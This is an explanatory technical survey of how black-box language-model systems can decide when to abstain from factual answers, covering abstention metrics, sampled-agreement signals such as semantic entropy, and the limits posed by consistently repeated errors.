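# Deciding when a black-box language model should abstain: sampled agreement, self-evaluation and consultation of other models

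## What abstention means when only the model's text can be seen

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, having learned from a very large body of writing which continuations are likely. People use these models to look up facts, but a model can answer just as fluently when it hasn't learned the fact, and its false answers, which researchers call hallucinations, look much like its true ones. One way to limit the damage is to build a system that sometimes withholds its answer, which is called abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention broadly as the refusal to answer a query, and its survey includes refusals of harmful requests and of questions that nobody could answer. The narrower problem is deciding when to abstain on factual questions that do have an answer. A system should do so when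 the answer it would otherwise give is probably wrong.

The idea is older than language models. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, put the age of prediction with a "reject option" at about sixty years. Ordinary tests give a question-answering system little reason to use the option. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile, as Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*

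### A signal and a threshold

Most abstaining systems follow one rule. The model produces an answer *a* to a question *q*. The system then computes a signal *s(q, a)*, a number that ought to be high when the answer is right and low when it is wrong, and compares it with a threshold *τ*:

- if *s(q, a)* > *τ*, give the answer;
- otherwise, abstain.

*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) states essentially this rule. Suppose the signal is the share of ten repeated answers that match the model's main answer. If eight match, the signal is 0.8, so a system with a threshold of 0.7 answers and one with a threshold of 0.9 abstains.

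Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of answers given. It usually lowers the error rate among them too, but with a poor signal it may remove a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Some signals, such as a plain yes-or-no verdict, leave little to adjust because the system can only follow or ignore them.

Whether a model should abstain depends on what that particular model gets wrong. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, distinguish this from identifying unanswerable questions, where the right behaviour is the same for every system. In selective answering, a strong model should answer some questions on which a weak one should abstain.

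### What a black box shows and hides

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token as it generates text. Someone who runs the model can read those probabilities and the internal states behind them, and the probability of the model's answer is the obvious signal for deciding whether it should abstain. A user with black-box access can only send prompts and read text. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) adopted this strict definition of black-box access in *Generating with Confidence*, partly because companies serve many models through interfaces that return only text.

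Researchers do not all use "black box" the same way. Kamath and colleagues, writing three years earlier, counted a method as black-box although it reads the model's highest answer probability through the interface. The term describes an interface more than a model, since access to the same model can change over time. GPT-4 did not expose its output probabilities when Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ran the experiments for *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but it did by the time the paper was published.

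Losing access to token probabilities does less harm than one might expect, because they measure how likely the wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally but the claim is false. The paper also compares methods with and without internal access and finds a small advantage for internal access, for example 0.605 against 0.522 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both scores are poor, however, so the small gap is weak evidence that text alone is good enough.

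Someone who sees only text still has four kinds of signal. Sampled agreement is how much the answers agree when the user asks the model the same question several times. A self-assessed truth probability is the model's estimate of the chance that its own answer is true; without token probabilities, the user has to ask the model to state this estimate in writing, as a verbalized confidence. With a reflection prompt, the user asks the model for a verdict, such as whether its answer is true or false, or whether it needs more information. Consultation uses other models' questions, feedback, counter-arguments or independent answers as evidence for or against the original answer.

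### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

To evaluate these signals, researchers take questions with known answers and record what the model would have said, including the answers that the system withheld. A grader (a rule, a model or a person) marks every answer right or wrong, and the choice of grader can affect which signal looks best. Since each answer is also either given or withheld, there are four possible outcomes. Their letters follow *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024), and the counts are for an invented system facing 100 questions.

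| | Model's answer right | Model's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System answers | A = 50 | C = 10 |
| System abstains | B = 15 | D = 25 |

The model answers 65 of the 100 questions correctly. By abstaining, the system withholds 25 of the 35 wrong answers, but also 15 of the correct ones.

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Feng and colleagues add four measures. Reliable accuracy is one minus the selective risk. Effective reliability is the number of right answers given minus the number of wrong answers given, divided by the total number of questions. Abstain accuracy is the share of questions on which the system either gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one. Abstain F1 scores abstention as a way of detecting wrong answers. Its precision is the share of withheld answers that were wrong, D/(B+D), here 25/40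 or 0.625. Its recall is the share of wrong answers that the system withheld, D/(C+D), here 25/35 or 0.714. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to 2D/(2D+B+C).

The table sets the invented system beside two that need no signal at all, one that answers everything and one that never answers.

| Measure | Formula | Invented system | Answers everything | Never answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
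| Coverage | (A+C)/100 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Selective risk | C/(A+C) | 0.17 | 0.35 | undefined |
| Reliable accuracy | A/(A+C) | 0.83 | 0.65 | undefined |
| Effective reliability | (A−C)/100 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Abstain accuracy | (A+D)/100 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Abstain F1 | 2D/(2D+B+C) | 0.67 | 0 | 0.52 |

Selective abstention raises accuracy on the answered questions from 0.65 to 0.83, and it still improves effective reliability, a score that penalizes lost coverage.

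The last column shows why no single number is enough. A system that never answers has an abstain recall of 1.0, since it withholds every wrong answer, and its F1 of 0.52 is far above that of the system that answers everything. Yet its coverage is zero, so it is useless. Selective risk can't be used to detect this problem because it is undefined (zero divided by zero) when the system gives no answers.

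This also happens outside invented examples. Feng and colleagues tested the small model Mistral-7B on Knowledge Crosswords, a set of hard questions that require several linked facts, using agreement among repeated answers as the signal. Abstain accuracy was 0.793 and abstain F1 was 0.880, but reliable accuracy was 0.210, meaning that roughly four in five of the answers the system gave were wrong. The published figures imply that the system answered about 16% of the questions and that the model would have been right on only about 12% of all the questions. When a model is wrong this often, abstain accuracy and abstain F1 mostly reward abstaining. A system that never answered would have scored about 0.88 on abstain accuracy and 0.94 on abstain F1, higher than the real system on both.

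Effective reliability resists this trick, but it has a built-in penalty for errors. In the version above, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the measure for systems that answer questions about images, lets the evaluator choose the penalty, *c*. A fully right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses *c*, and an abstention scores 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right therefore has an expected score of *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). The break-even point is 0.5 at *c* = 1, about 0.91 at *c* = 10, and about 0.99 at *c* = 100.

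Terven and colleagues derive the same trade-off from the confidence that the user requires, *τ*. A right answer scores 1 − *τ* and a wrong one scores −*τ*, so the expected score for answering is positive exactly when *p* > *τ*. When *τ* is 0.85, one wrong answer loses as many points as 5.7 right answers gain.

The penalty for a wrong answer can reverse a ranking. At *c* = 10, the hypothetical system scores (50 − 100)/100, or −0.50, while a system that never answers scores zero. Never answering is therefore a serious baseline wherever errors are heavily penalized. Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to decide which answers to release, and on one of their two question sets it still scored worse than never answering.

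Signals are also hard to compare because two signals rarely lead to the same coverage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Of all questions asked, the first model gets fewer wrong (0.05% against 8%) and the second gets more right (72% against 4.95%). Neither figure shows which model abstains better, because the second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most trusted 5% of answers, and even withholding answers at random reduces the number of errors per question asked. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare error rates at matched coverage, adjusting one system's threshold until it answers as often as the other.

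Published tables often don't control for the share of questions each system answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Feng and colleagues report a reliable accuracy of 0.947 for ChatGPT when the system challenges its answers with opposing passages from other models, and 0.766 when it uses agreement among repeated answers. On effective reliability, the first system scores lower, at 0.306 against 0.424. It answers only about a third of the questions, while the second answers about four fifths, so the differences in score mainly reflect how often each system abstains.

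### Ranking, calibration and a usable threshold

The measures so far apply to a system whose threshold is already set. Researchers also want to judge the signal itself, and three of its properties are easy to confuse.

Ranking is the ability to put right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher signal than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. In the invented system, if the only signal is the decision to answer or abstain, many pairs tie and AUROC is 0.74.

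Farquhar and colleagues also use the area under the rejection-accuracy curve. They withhold a growing share of the least trusted answers, record the accuracy of the rest each time, and average the results. This is closer to what a user would experience, but it depends on how accurate the model already was. Withholding answers at random leaves accuracy unchanged on average, so the expected score is the model's overall accuracy. A score of 0.80 is therefore impressive for a model that is right half the time, but no better than random withholding for one that is right 80% of the time.

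A signal is well calibrated if its values match actual accuracy. For example, about 80% of answers with a signal of 0.8 should be right. Expected calibration error measures how far a signal is from this. To compute it, Cole and colleagues sort answers by signal into ten groups of equal size, take the gap between average signal and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps.

A signal can have one of these properties without the other. Take four answers:

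| Answer | Signal | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right |
| 2 | 0.98 | right |
| 3 | 0.97 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.96 | wrong |

Every right answer outranks every wrong one, so AUROC is a perfect 1, and a threshold of 0.975 separates them without a mistake. But the average signal is 0.975 while the accuracy is 0.5, so with all four answers in one group the calibration error is 0.475, which is very poor. Someone who took the signals for probabilities and set a cautious-looking threshold of 0.9 would release all four answers. If the signal were instead 0.5 for every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing which answers to withhold.

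Abstention therefore depends first on how well a confidence signal ranks answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv require only that a confidence function order them coherently, and Lin and colleagues likewise argue that overconfidence in language models is worth examining only once the ranking is informative. Fixing calibration does not necessarily fix ranking. Whitehead and colleagues note that temperature scaling, a popular correction, leaves the order of the answers unchanged and so has no effect on the trade-off between coverage and risk. However, Kamath and colleagues point out that miscalibration does harm selection when a signal is overconfident on some kinds of question and not on others, because answers to the mixed questions are then ranked in the wrong order.

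A signal may rank answers well and still lack the third property, a threshold that meets the user's needs. The usual test is to fix an accuracy, say 80%, and find the largest share of questions the system can answer at that accuracy, called its coverage. Cole and colleagues measured coverage, AUROC and calibration error for Google's PaLM model on unambiguous questions that people had typed into a search engine. The probability of the answer had the best AUROC, 0.843 against 0.830 for agreement among repeated answers. Agreement had the smaller calibration error (0.103 against 0.141) and slightly higher coverage at 80% accuracy (45.4% against 44.2%). These differences are small, but they show that the best signal can depend on the measure.

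Coverage at a fixed accuracy also depends heavily on how accurate the model is before it abstains. When Cole and colleagues had PaLM verify its own answers, the AUROC of that signal was similar on two sets of questions (0.712 and 0.740), but coverage at 80% accuracy was 9.0% on the first and 81.8% on the second. Most of the difference comes from the questions. PaLM answered 51.7% of the first set correctly and 72.5% of the second, so the second set had far fewer wrong answers to filter out.

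The benefit of a better confidence signal also depends on the operating point. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), replacing a likelihood-based score with self-verification cut one seven-billion-parameter model's error at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%. With the error held at 10%, the same change raised coverage from 0.9% to 46.3%. Under a strict error limit, even a model with high average accuracy can be limited to answering few questions. The best image-question models that Whitehead and colleagues tested were over 70% accurate, but when their own probabilities were used to decide when to abstain, they could answer fewer than 7.5% of questions at a 1% error rate.

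Coverage figures of this kind usually benefit from hindsight, because the evaluator picks the best threshold using the same questions that are scored. A working system has to fix its threshold beforehand, using a held-out set of labelled questions. Feng and colleagues choose the threshold that minimizes B + C, the number of right answers withheld plus the number of wrong answers given. This is equivalent to maximizing abstain accuracy, and it treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

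Geifman and El-Yaniv let the user set a maximum error rate instead. Their procedure searches for a threshold on the labelled set and computes an upper bound on the true error rate, with a small, known chance that the bound fails. On a standard set of small images, with a target of 1%, the system answered 78.6% of new cases and was wrong on 0.92% of those it answered. The guarantee requires only a ranking of cases, so in principle it would work with a signal taken from a model's text. It also requires new questions to come from the same source as the labelled ones, and users of a public question-answering system have no reason to limit themselves to such questions.

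## Agreement among repeated answers and how it is measured

A language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next token, which usually gives the same answer. At temperature 1 it samples from its probabilities unchanged, and settings in between shift probability towards the more likely tokens. A user with black-box access can therefore ask the same question ten times, each time in a new conversation, and count how often the answers match.

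Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, explain why this count should be related to error. If a model has learned the answer well, most of the probability lies on that answer and the samples repeat it. If it hasn't, it still has to continue the text, so the probability spreads over answers that look plausible. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, illustrate this with two prompts. "Lionel Messi is a" has an obvious continuation because the footballer appears often in training text, while "John Smith is a" leaves many professions about equally likely.

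Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that is asked for the target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes gives the right variant of a protein (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (KRAS G12D). They call such errors confabulations, meaning wrong answers that are also arbitrary because they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Repeated sampling can expose confabulations but not a falsehood that the model has learned firmly, because every sample then contains the same mistake.

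### Five measures of agreement

The system first needs an answer to judge. Farquhar and colleagues generate it at temperature 0.1, as the model's best guess, and then draw ten further answers at temperature 1. Suppose that a system has drawn *k* samples and sorted them into *m* groups of answers with the same meaning, and that group *i* contains *nᵢ* answers. Researchers have used at least five measures of how far the samples agree:

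- Repetition is the share of samples that match the low-temperature answer.
- The plurality share is the share of samples in the largest group, whether or not the low-temperature answer belongs to it.
- Diversity is 1 − *m*/*k*, or one minus the number of different answers divided by the number of samples. Despite its name, a high value means that the answers vary little.
- Discrete semantic entropy is −Σ (*nᵢ*/*k*) log(*nᵢ*/*k*), summed over the groups. It is zero when all the samples agree and log *k* when they all differ.
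- Mean pairwise distance is 1 − (1/*k*²) Σ *E*(*aᵢ*, *aⱼ*). Here *E* is an entailment model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how far one answer implies another. The sum covers every ordered pair of samples, including each sample paired with itself.

The first three measures rise with agreement and the last two rise with disagreement, so a system that uses the last two has to reverse their sign before applying a threshold.

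Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, which applies this measure to the meanings of answers. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy of the wordings is still 0.94, but the entropy of the meanings is only 0.33. Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for the entropy of exact wordings.

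The original version of semantic entropy weights each group of answers by token probabilities. The discrete version uses only the number of answers in each group, so a black-box user can compute it, and it seems to perform nearly as well. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, later found that the two sets of weights were almost identical on average.

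The measures can give different results for the same samples. The table compares two sets of ten answers, one split 6-1-1-1-1 and the other 6-4. The values assume that the low-temperature answer belongs to the group of six, and that the entailment model scores pairs of answers 1 within a group and 0 between groups. Entropies are in nats (natural logarithms).

| Measure | Split 6-1-1-1-1 | Split 6-4 |
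|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Plurality share | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Diversity | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 1.23 | 0.67 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.60 | 0.48 |

Repetition and the plurality share depend only on the support for one answer, so the two sets tie. On the other three measures, the scattered set scores as more doubtful. Its diversity score reflects five different answers instead of two, regardless of how often each one occurs. A 9-1 split would therefore score 0.8, the same as 6-4, although it shows much stronger agreement. Entropy depends on both the number of groups and their sizes. Mean pairwise distance here is the chance that two answers picked at random from the ten, with replacement, will differ.

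The scattered set may not deserve less trust. In both sets, four of the ten samples contradict the main answer. Four unrelated alternatives might be noise around an answer the model has learned fairly well, but the same alternative appearing four times is a serious rival and may be correct.

Entropy and distance also describe the whole set of samples, not the answer the system would give. If the low-temperature answer in the second set belonged to the group of four, repetition would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 and the other four measures would stay the same. Repetition is therefore the only one of the five that can show when the system's answer is in the minority.

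All these values are estimates from a small sample. If the model's true rate of producing the main answer is 0.6, the share observed in ten samples has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/10), or about 0.15. About one time in six, at least eight of the ten samples will match, and a system with a threshold of 0.7 will answer even though the true rate is below the threshold. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

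### Agreement in longer texts

These measures suit short answers. Two biographies of the same person will hardly ever match as a whole, even if every statement in both is true. Manakul and colleagues therefore score each sentence separately. Their method, SelfCheckGPT, takes a main text and *N* further texts that the model has written from the same prompt, and checks each sentence of the main text against every sample. In the version with an entailment model, the score of sentence *rᵢ* is

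*S*(*i*) = (1/*N*) Σ *P*(contradict | *rᵢ*, *Sⁿ*),

the average probability that a sample *Sⁿ* contradicts the sentence. A score near 1 suggests a hallucination. In another version, a language model reads each sample and says whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, so a sentence that 15 of 20 samples support gets a score of 0.25.

The two versions handle omissions differently. A sample that leaves out a person's date of birth neither supports nor contradicts the date in the main text. The version that asks whether the sample supports the text should get a "no", which increases the doubt about the date. The entailment version discards the "neutral" category and rescales the other two, so its score depends on how the entailment model divides the remaining probability between "entailment" and "contradiction", even though neither applies.

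To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and drew 20 samples for each at temperature 1. Annotators found some inaccuracy in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Performance was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where the chance level is the percentage of sentences in the target class. For identifying accurate sentences, chance was 27.0 and GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 54.0. The entailment version, at 66.1, and the version based on asking about support, at 67.1, did better using only text. On the harder task of finding wholly false sentences in passages that were not entirely false, the best version scored 53.2 against a chance level of 29.7.

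For long texts, Farquhar and colleagues avoid the problem of omissions by asking questions about each claim, so that every sample has to address it. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, they generated questions that it might answer, drew three new answers to each question, and computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This method needs many more calls to the model.

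### An early result with PaLM

Cole and colleagues' result on clear questions, where repetition did slightly worse than the probability of the answer, was part of a larger comparison. They drew ten samples at temperature 0.5 from the largest PaLM model and counted two answers as the same only if they matched exactly, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. Natural Questions contains real search queries, and TriviaQA contains trivia questions. AmbigQA contains both clear and ambiguous search queries, and SituatedQA contains questions whose answers depend on a time or place. The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

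| Questions | Likelihood of the answer | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, unambiguous only | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.829 | 0.844 |
| AmbigQA | 0.731 | 0.767 | 0.821 |
| SituatedQA, time | 0.757 | 0.772 | 0.797 |
| SituatedQA, place | 0.759 | 0.743 | 0.800 |

Repetition and likelihood perform about equally well on the first two sets, with one slightly ahead on each. Cole and colleagues suspect that repetition did better on TriviaQA because they had not removed its ambiguous questions. The AmbigQA results fit that explanation. Repetition leads there by 0.09, and at 80% accuracy it lets the system answer 26.2% of the questions, compared with 17.4% for likelihood.

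Part of that lead may come from the set-up. For the ambiguous sets, examples in the prompt led the model to write out an interpretation of an unclear question before answering it. The likelihood then also covers the wording of the interpretation, which Cole and colleagues note makes it a worse measure of confidence in the answer. The marking was also generous, since an answer counted as right if it was correct under any interpretation. Stricter marking lowered the scores on AmbigQA only slightly, to 0.812 for repetition and 0.724 for likelihood.

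The results for Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained further to follow instructions, are more relevant to current chat models, which have had similar training. On AmbigQA, repetition allowed 52.9% coverage at 80% accuracy, compared with 27.3% for likelihood. But on the clear questions, repetition had a lower AUROC than likelihood (0.797 compared with 0.833). In this one family of models from 2022, agreement was therefore a good substitute for token probabilities on clear questions and an improvement on unclear ones.

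### When the question causes the disagreement

Samples can disagree because the model lacks the answer or because the question has more than one meaning. Cole and colleagues write the probability of answer *a* to question *q* as

*P*(*a* | *q*) = Σ *P*(*a* | *d*) *P*(*d* | *q*),

where *d* runs over the possible meanings of the question. One question in AmbigQA is "Where does the new fallout game take place?", which depends on which game in the series the user has in mind. Suppose that a model takes it to mean one game 60% of the time and another game 40% of the time, and always gives the right location for each. On average, ten samples will split 6-4 even though the model lacks no knowledge. A model that has settled on one game but wavers between two locations can produce exactly the same split.

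The counts alone can't separate these cases. Cole and colleagues tried to predict whether annotators had marked a question as ambiguous, using the amount of disagreement, the number of different answers, the model's tendency to write an interpretation, and a direct request to classify the question. The best method was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for labeling every question ambiguous. One possible reason is that nearly any question is ambiguous outside its original context. "Who won more games between the Packers and the Bears?" looks clear, but the answer depends on the date.

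The cause matters because the two cases call for different responses. If the model lacks the answer, the system should abstain. If the question is unclear, the system could ask the user what they mean, or state an interpretation and answer that. Having the model write its interpretation before answering makes the latter possible. It might also help find the cause, since a system could check whether samples with the same interpretation agree. Cole and colleagues instead measured agreement over all the final answers, whatever the interpretation.

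Some clear questions also have several right answers. McCabe and colleagues built a set of 131 questions like "Name a continent on Earth". One of them asks for a piece of classical music by Beethoven and has hundreds of right answers. A model that names a different real piece each time would get the worst possible agreement score even though every answer is right.

### Temperature

How much a model's samples agree depends partly on the temperature. At temperature 0 the samples nearly always match, so their agreement carries almost no information. At a very high temperature they vary even when the model has learned the answer well. Kuhn and colleagues describe the choice of temperature as a balance between accurate and varied samples, and found that it could affect performance significantly. Farquhar and colleagues, working with newer models, did not find their method particularly sensitive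 to the details of sampling.

Temperature can also change which of two questions looks more doubtful. A temperature of *T* raises each token probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the answers are one token long and the two splits in the earlier example are the model's exact probabilities at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the main answer in the scattered case rises from 0.6 to 0.90, because the other answers, each unlikely to begin with, almost disappear. In the 6-4 case it rises only to 0.69. The expected entropy is now lower for the scattered case (0.46 against 0.62), the reverse of the order at temperature 1. It is therefore unsafe to use a threshold chosen at one temperature at another.

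Direct tests of temperature are limited. *HACK* (2025) compared temperatures of 0.5 and 1 on Mistral models and found more hallucinations with low semantic entropy at 0.5, which would be expected if lower temperatures hide some of the model's uncertainty. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) tested a related signal, how entropy changes over the steps of a worked solution. Solutions with the favourable pattern were correct more often than the others, by 23.1 percentage points at temperature 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5 and 21.9 at 0.7. With 300 problems at each setting, these gaps vary little enough across temperatures that the variation could easily be due to chance, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one temperature. *SIMBA UQ* (2025) draws samples at several temperatures instead of choosing one.

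### Deciding whether two answers match

Exact matching takes little compute and works for names, numbers and multiple-choice letters. It fails when the model answers in sentences, because two sentences can express the same fact in different words. The usual remedy is to group two answers only if an entailment model judges that each implies the other. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), for example, requires a probability of entailment above 0.5 in both directions.

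Implication in one direction is not enough to group two answers together, because a precise answer implies a vaguer one. "1 October 1998" implies "1998", but not the reverse. Requiring implication in both directions sometimes causes a false alarm. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service, some samples gave the full date and others only the year. The clustering separated these compatible answers, and the resulting entropy indicated a confabulation.

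Mean pairwise distance can reduce this problem because it can count one-way entailment. If two samples give the full date and one gives only the year, an ideal entailment model sets seven of the nine matrix entries to 1, so the distance is 0.22. If the system first sorts the samples into strict groups, only five entries are 1 and the distance is 0.44.

Entailment models are fairly accurate at this task. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generated answers by hand and found their test was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about given passages. McCabe and colleagues compared several tests with human grouping of GPT-4o-mini's answers to questions with many possible answers. When the answers to a question did not all mean the same thing, a small entailment model matched the human grouping on 85% of pairs, and GPT-4o-mini, used as the judge, matched it on 84%.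 Methods that compare numerical representations of the texts ranged from 66% to 82%, depending mostly on a distance setting. A small entailment model therefore seems good enough, while these similarity methods need tuning.

More elaborate matching does not always improve the signal. Cole and colleagues briefly tried a trained equivalence model and a measure of word overlap on their short answers, and neither improved results meaningfully. *SIMBA UQ* compares longer outputs by the words they share and recommends such measures for agreement-based signals. However, word overlap has a weakness for factual answers, because two sentences can share all their words except the name or date that matters.

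### The number of samples and the choice of measure

Each additional sample requires another call to the model. In the experiments of Cole and colleagues, the AUROC of repetition on clear questions rose from 0.789 with three samples to 0.811 with five and 0.830 with ten. On AmbigQA the gain was larger, from 0.769 to 0.821, and coverage at 80% accuracy rose from 16.7% to 26.2%. Most of that increase had come by the fifth sample. Manakul and colleagues found a similar pattern in long texts, where the correlation between their passage scores and human judgements was 0.765 with four samples and 0.783 with twenty.

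*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) similarly reports that, for a Llama model on Natural Questions, AUROC changed little between 5 and 25 samples, while calibration improved up to about 10. Five samples may therefore be enough to rank answers, but users who want to interpret the signal as a probability have reason to draw ten.

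Small samples also tend to underestimate entropy, because meanings that haven't appeared yet contribute nothing to it. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025), the measured entropy of GPT-4o's answers to 175 programming problems rose from 1.22 with 5 samples to 2.23 with 30. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* divides entropy by the log of the number of samples to make values comparable across sample counts. This equalizes the maximum, but values below it can still differ. A 60-40 split between two meanings gives 0.29 with ten samples and 0.22 with twenty. Anyone who changes the sample count should therefore choose the threshold again.

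McCabe and colleagues tried to correct the underestimate with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If *k* samples contain *m* meanings, *f* of which appear only once, the estimated total is *mk*/(*k* − *f*). For the 6-1-1-1-1 split this gives 5 × 10/(10 − 4), or about 8.3, which suggests that further samples would reveal new answers. For the 6-4 split it gives 2. They then combined this estimate with a graded count of meanings that Lin and colleagues had derived from the entailment matrix.

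On five open models with up to 12 billion parameters, the combined count was among the best of eleven signals for detecting wrong answers. The graded count alone did about equally well, as did kernel language entropy, a more complex measure that also uses an entailment matrix. Plain discrete semantic entropy, semantic entropy with token probabilities and the simple number of observed meanings all ranked between seventh and eleventh, so the gain came from refining the count of meanings. The rankings do not show how large the differences are.

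Xue and colleagues estimated how much a better formula could improve on existing measures. They trained a neural network to predict hallucinations from the entailment matrix, using labelled answers from three open models on two sets of questions, and took its performance as an approximate ceiling. The best existing measure came close to this ceiling in every setting. The best measure varied between settings, but mean pairwise distance was consistently among the stronger ones. The network's only input was the matrix, so the result doesn't rule out gains from better sampling or a better entailment model. But it suggests that the choice between the leading formulas matters little.

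Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, tested agreement on more capable systems (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5). They gave each model 130 tasks, comprising school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and instructions with a checkable rule. They drew five samples per task at temperature 0.7 and took the most common answer as final. AUROC ranged from 0.643 for GPT-4o to 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The GPT-4o figure is very uncertain (95% interval 0.514 to 0.768) because that model made few errors. Arana and colleagues also report that semantic entropy had no advantage over simple matching, but their version of it also relied on exact matching for these tasks, so the result does not show whether semantic entropy would help with free-text answers.

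The simplest rule, to answer only when all five samples agree, worked well. The final answer was wrong in 9.5% of the 421 cases with full agreement and in 61.6% of the 99 cases with any disagreement. However, the rule missed 40 of the 101 errors, because all five samples agreed in those cases. When four of the five samples agreed, the published coverage and accuracy figures imply that the majority answer was right only about 46% of the time, so a system that read the plurality share of 0.8 as an 80% chance of being right would have been much too confident.

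## Wrong answers that a model repeats

Those 40 errors were consistent errors, wrong answers that a model repeats when asked the same question. For example, Xue and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct ten times who first sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". Nine answers named Elkie Brooks and one correctly named Chris Rea. The mean pairwise distance was 0.183, about what any 9-1 split produces, so a system that relied on agreement would very likely have given the wrong singer.

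### From agreement to truth

To get from "the samples agree" to "the answer is right", a user has to accept three premises:

- When the samples agree, the model gives that answer to this prompt with high probability.
- When the model gives an answer with high probability, it has learned from its training text that this is the answer to the question.
- What the model has learned is true.

The step from matching samples to high probability is statistical, and it is the easiest to make reliable, by drawing more samples. If a model gives an answer 74% of the time, ten samples will all match that answer about once in twenty attempts, but fifty samples almost never will. A low temperature can also exaggerate agreement, but it can't fully explain consistent errors, because *HACK* found wrong answers with low semantic entropy at temperature 1 as well as at 0.5.

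A model can also assign a high probability to an answer without knowing whether it is correct. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) give an example from psychology in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. A language model may likewise respond to familiar wording with a familiar answer. In a multiple-choice test, it may favour one position in the list of options.

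Finally, a model can learn a falsehood as firmly as a fact. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that many people get wrong because they share a misconception. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy over five samples reached an AUROC of only 0.58 on this set. Mean entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, so the samples mostly agreed in both cases.

Drawing more samples shows more precisely which answer the model is most likely to give, but not why it gives that answer or whether the answer is true.

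### How often unanimous answers are wrong

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for consistent errors by comparing a model's answer at temperature 0 with 15 more drawn at temperature 0.5. If the first answer was wrong, it counted as a consistent error when an entailment model judged that all 16 answers implied one another, and as an inconsistent error otherwise. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Resampling can therefore catch a smaller share of a larger model's errors.

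On four of these and similar models, semantic entropy separated inconsistent errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, around or below chance. This is largely because the samples for a consistent error agree by definition, so their entropy is close to zero, while some right answers have more varied samples and higher entropy.

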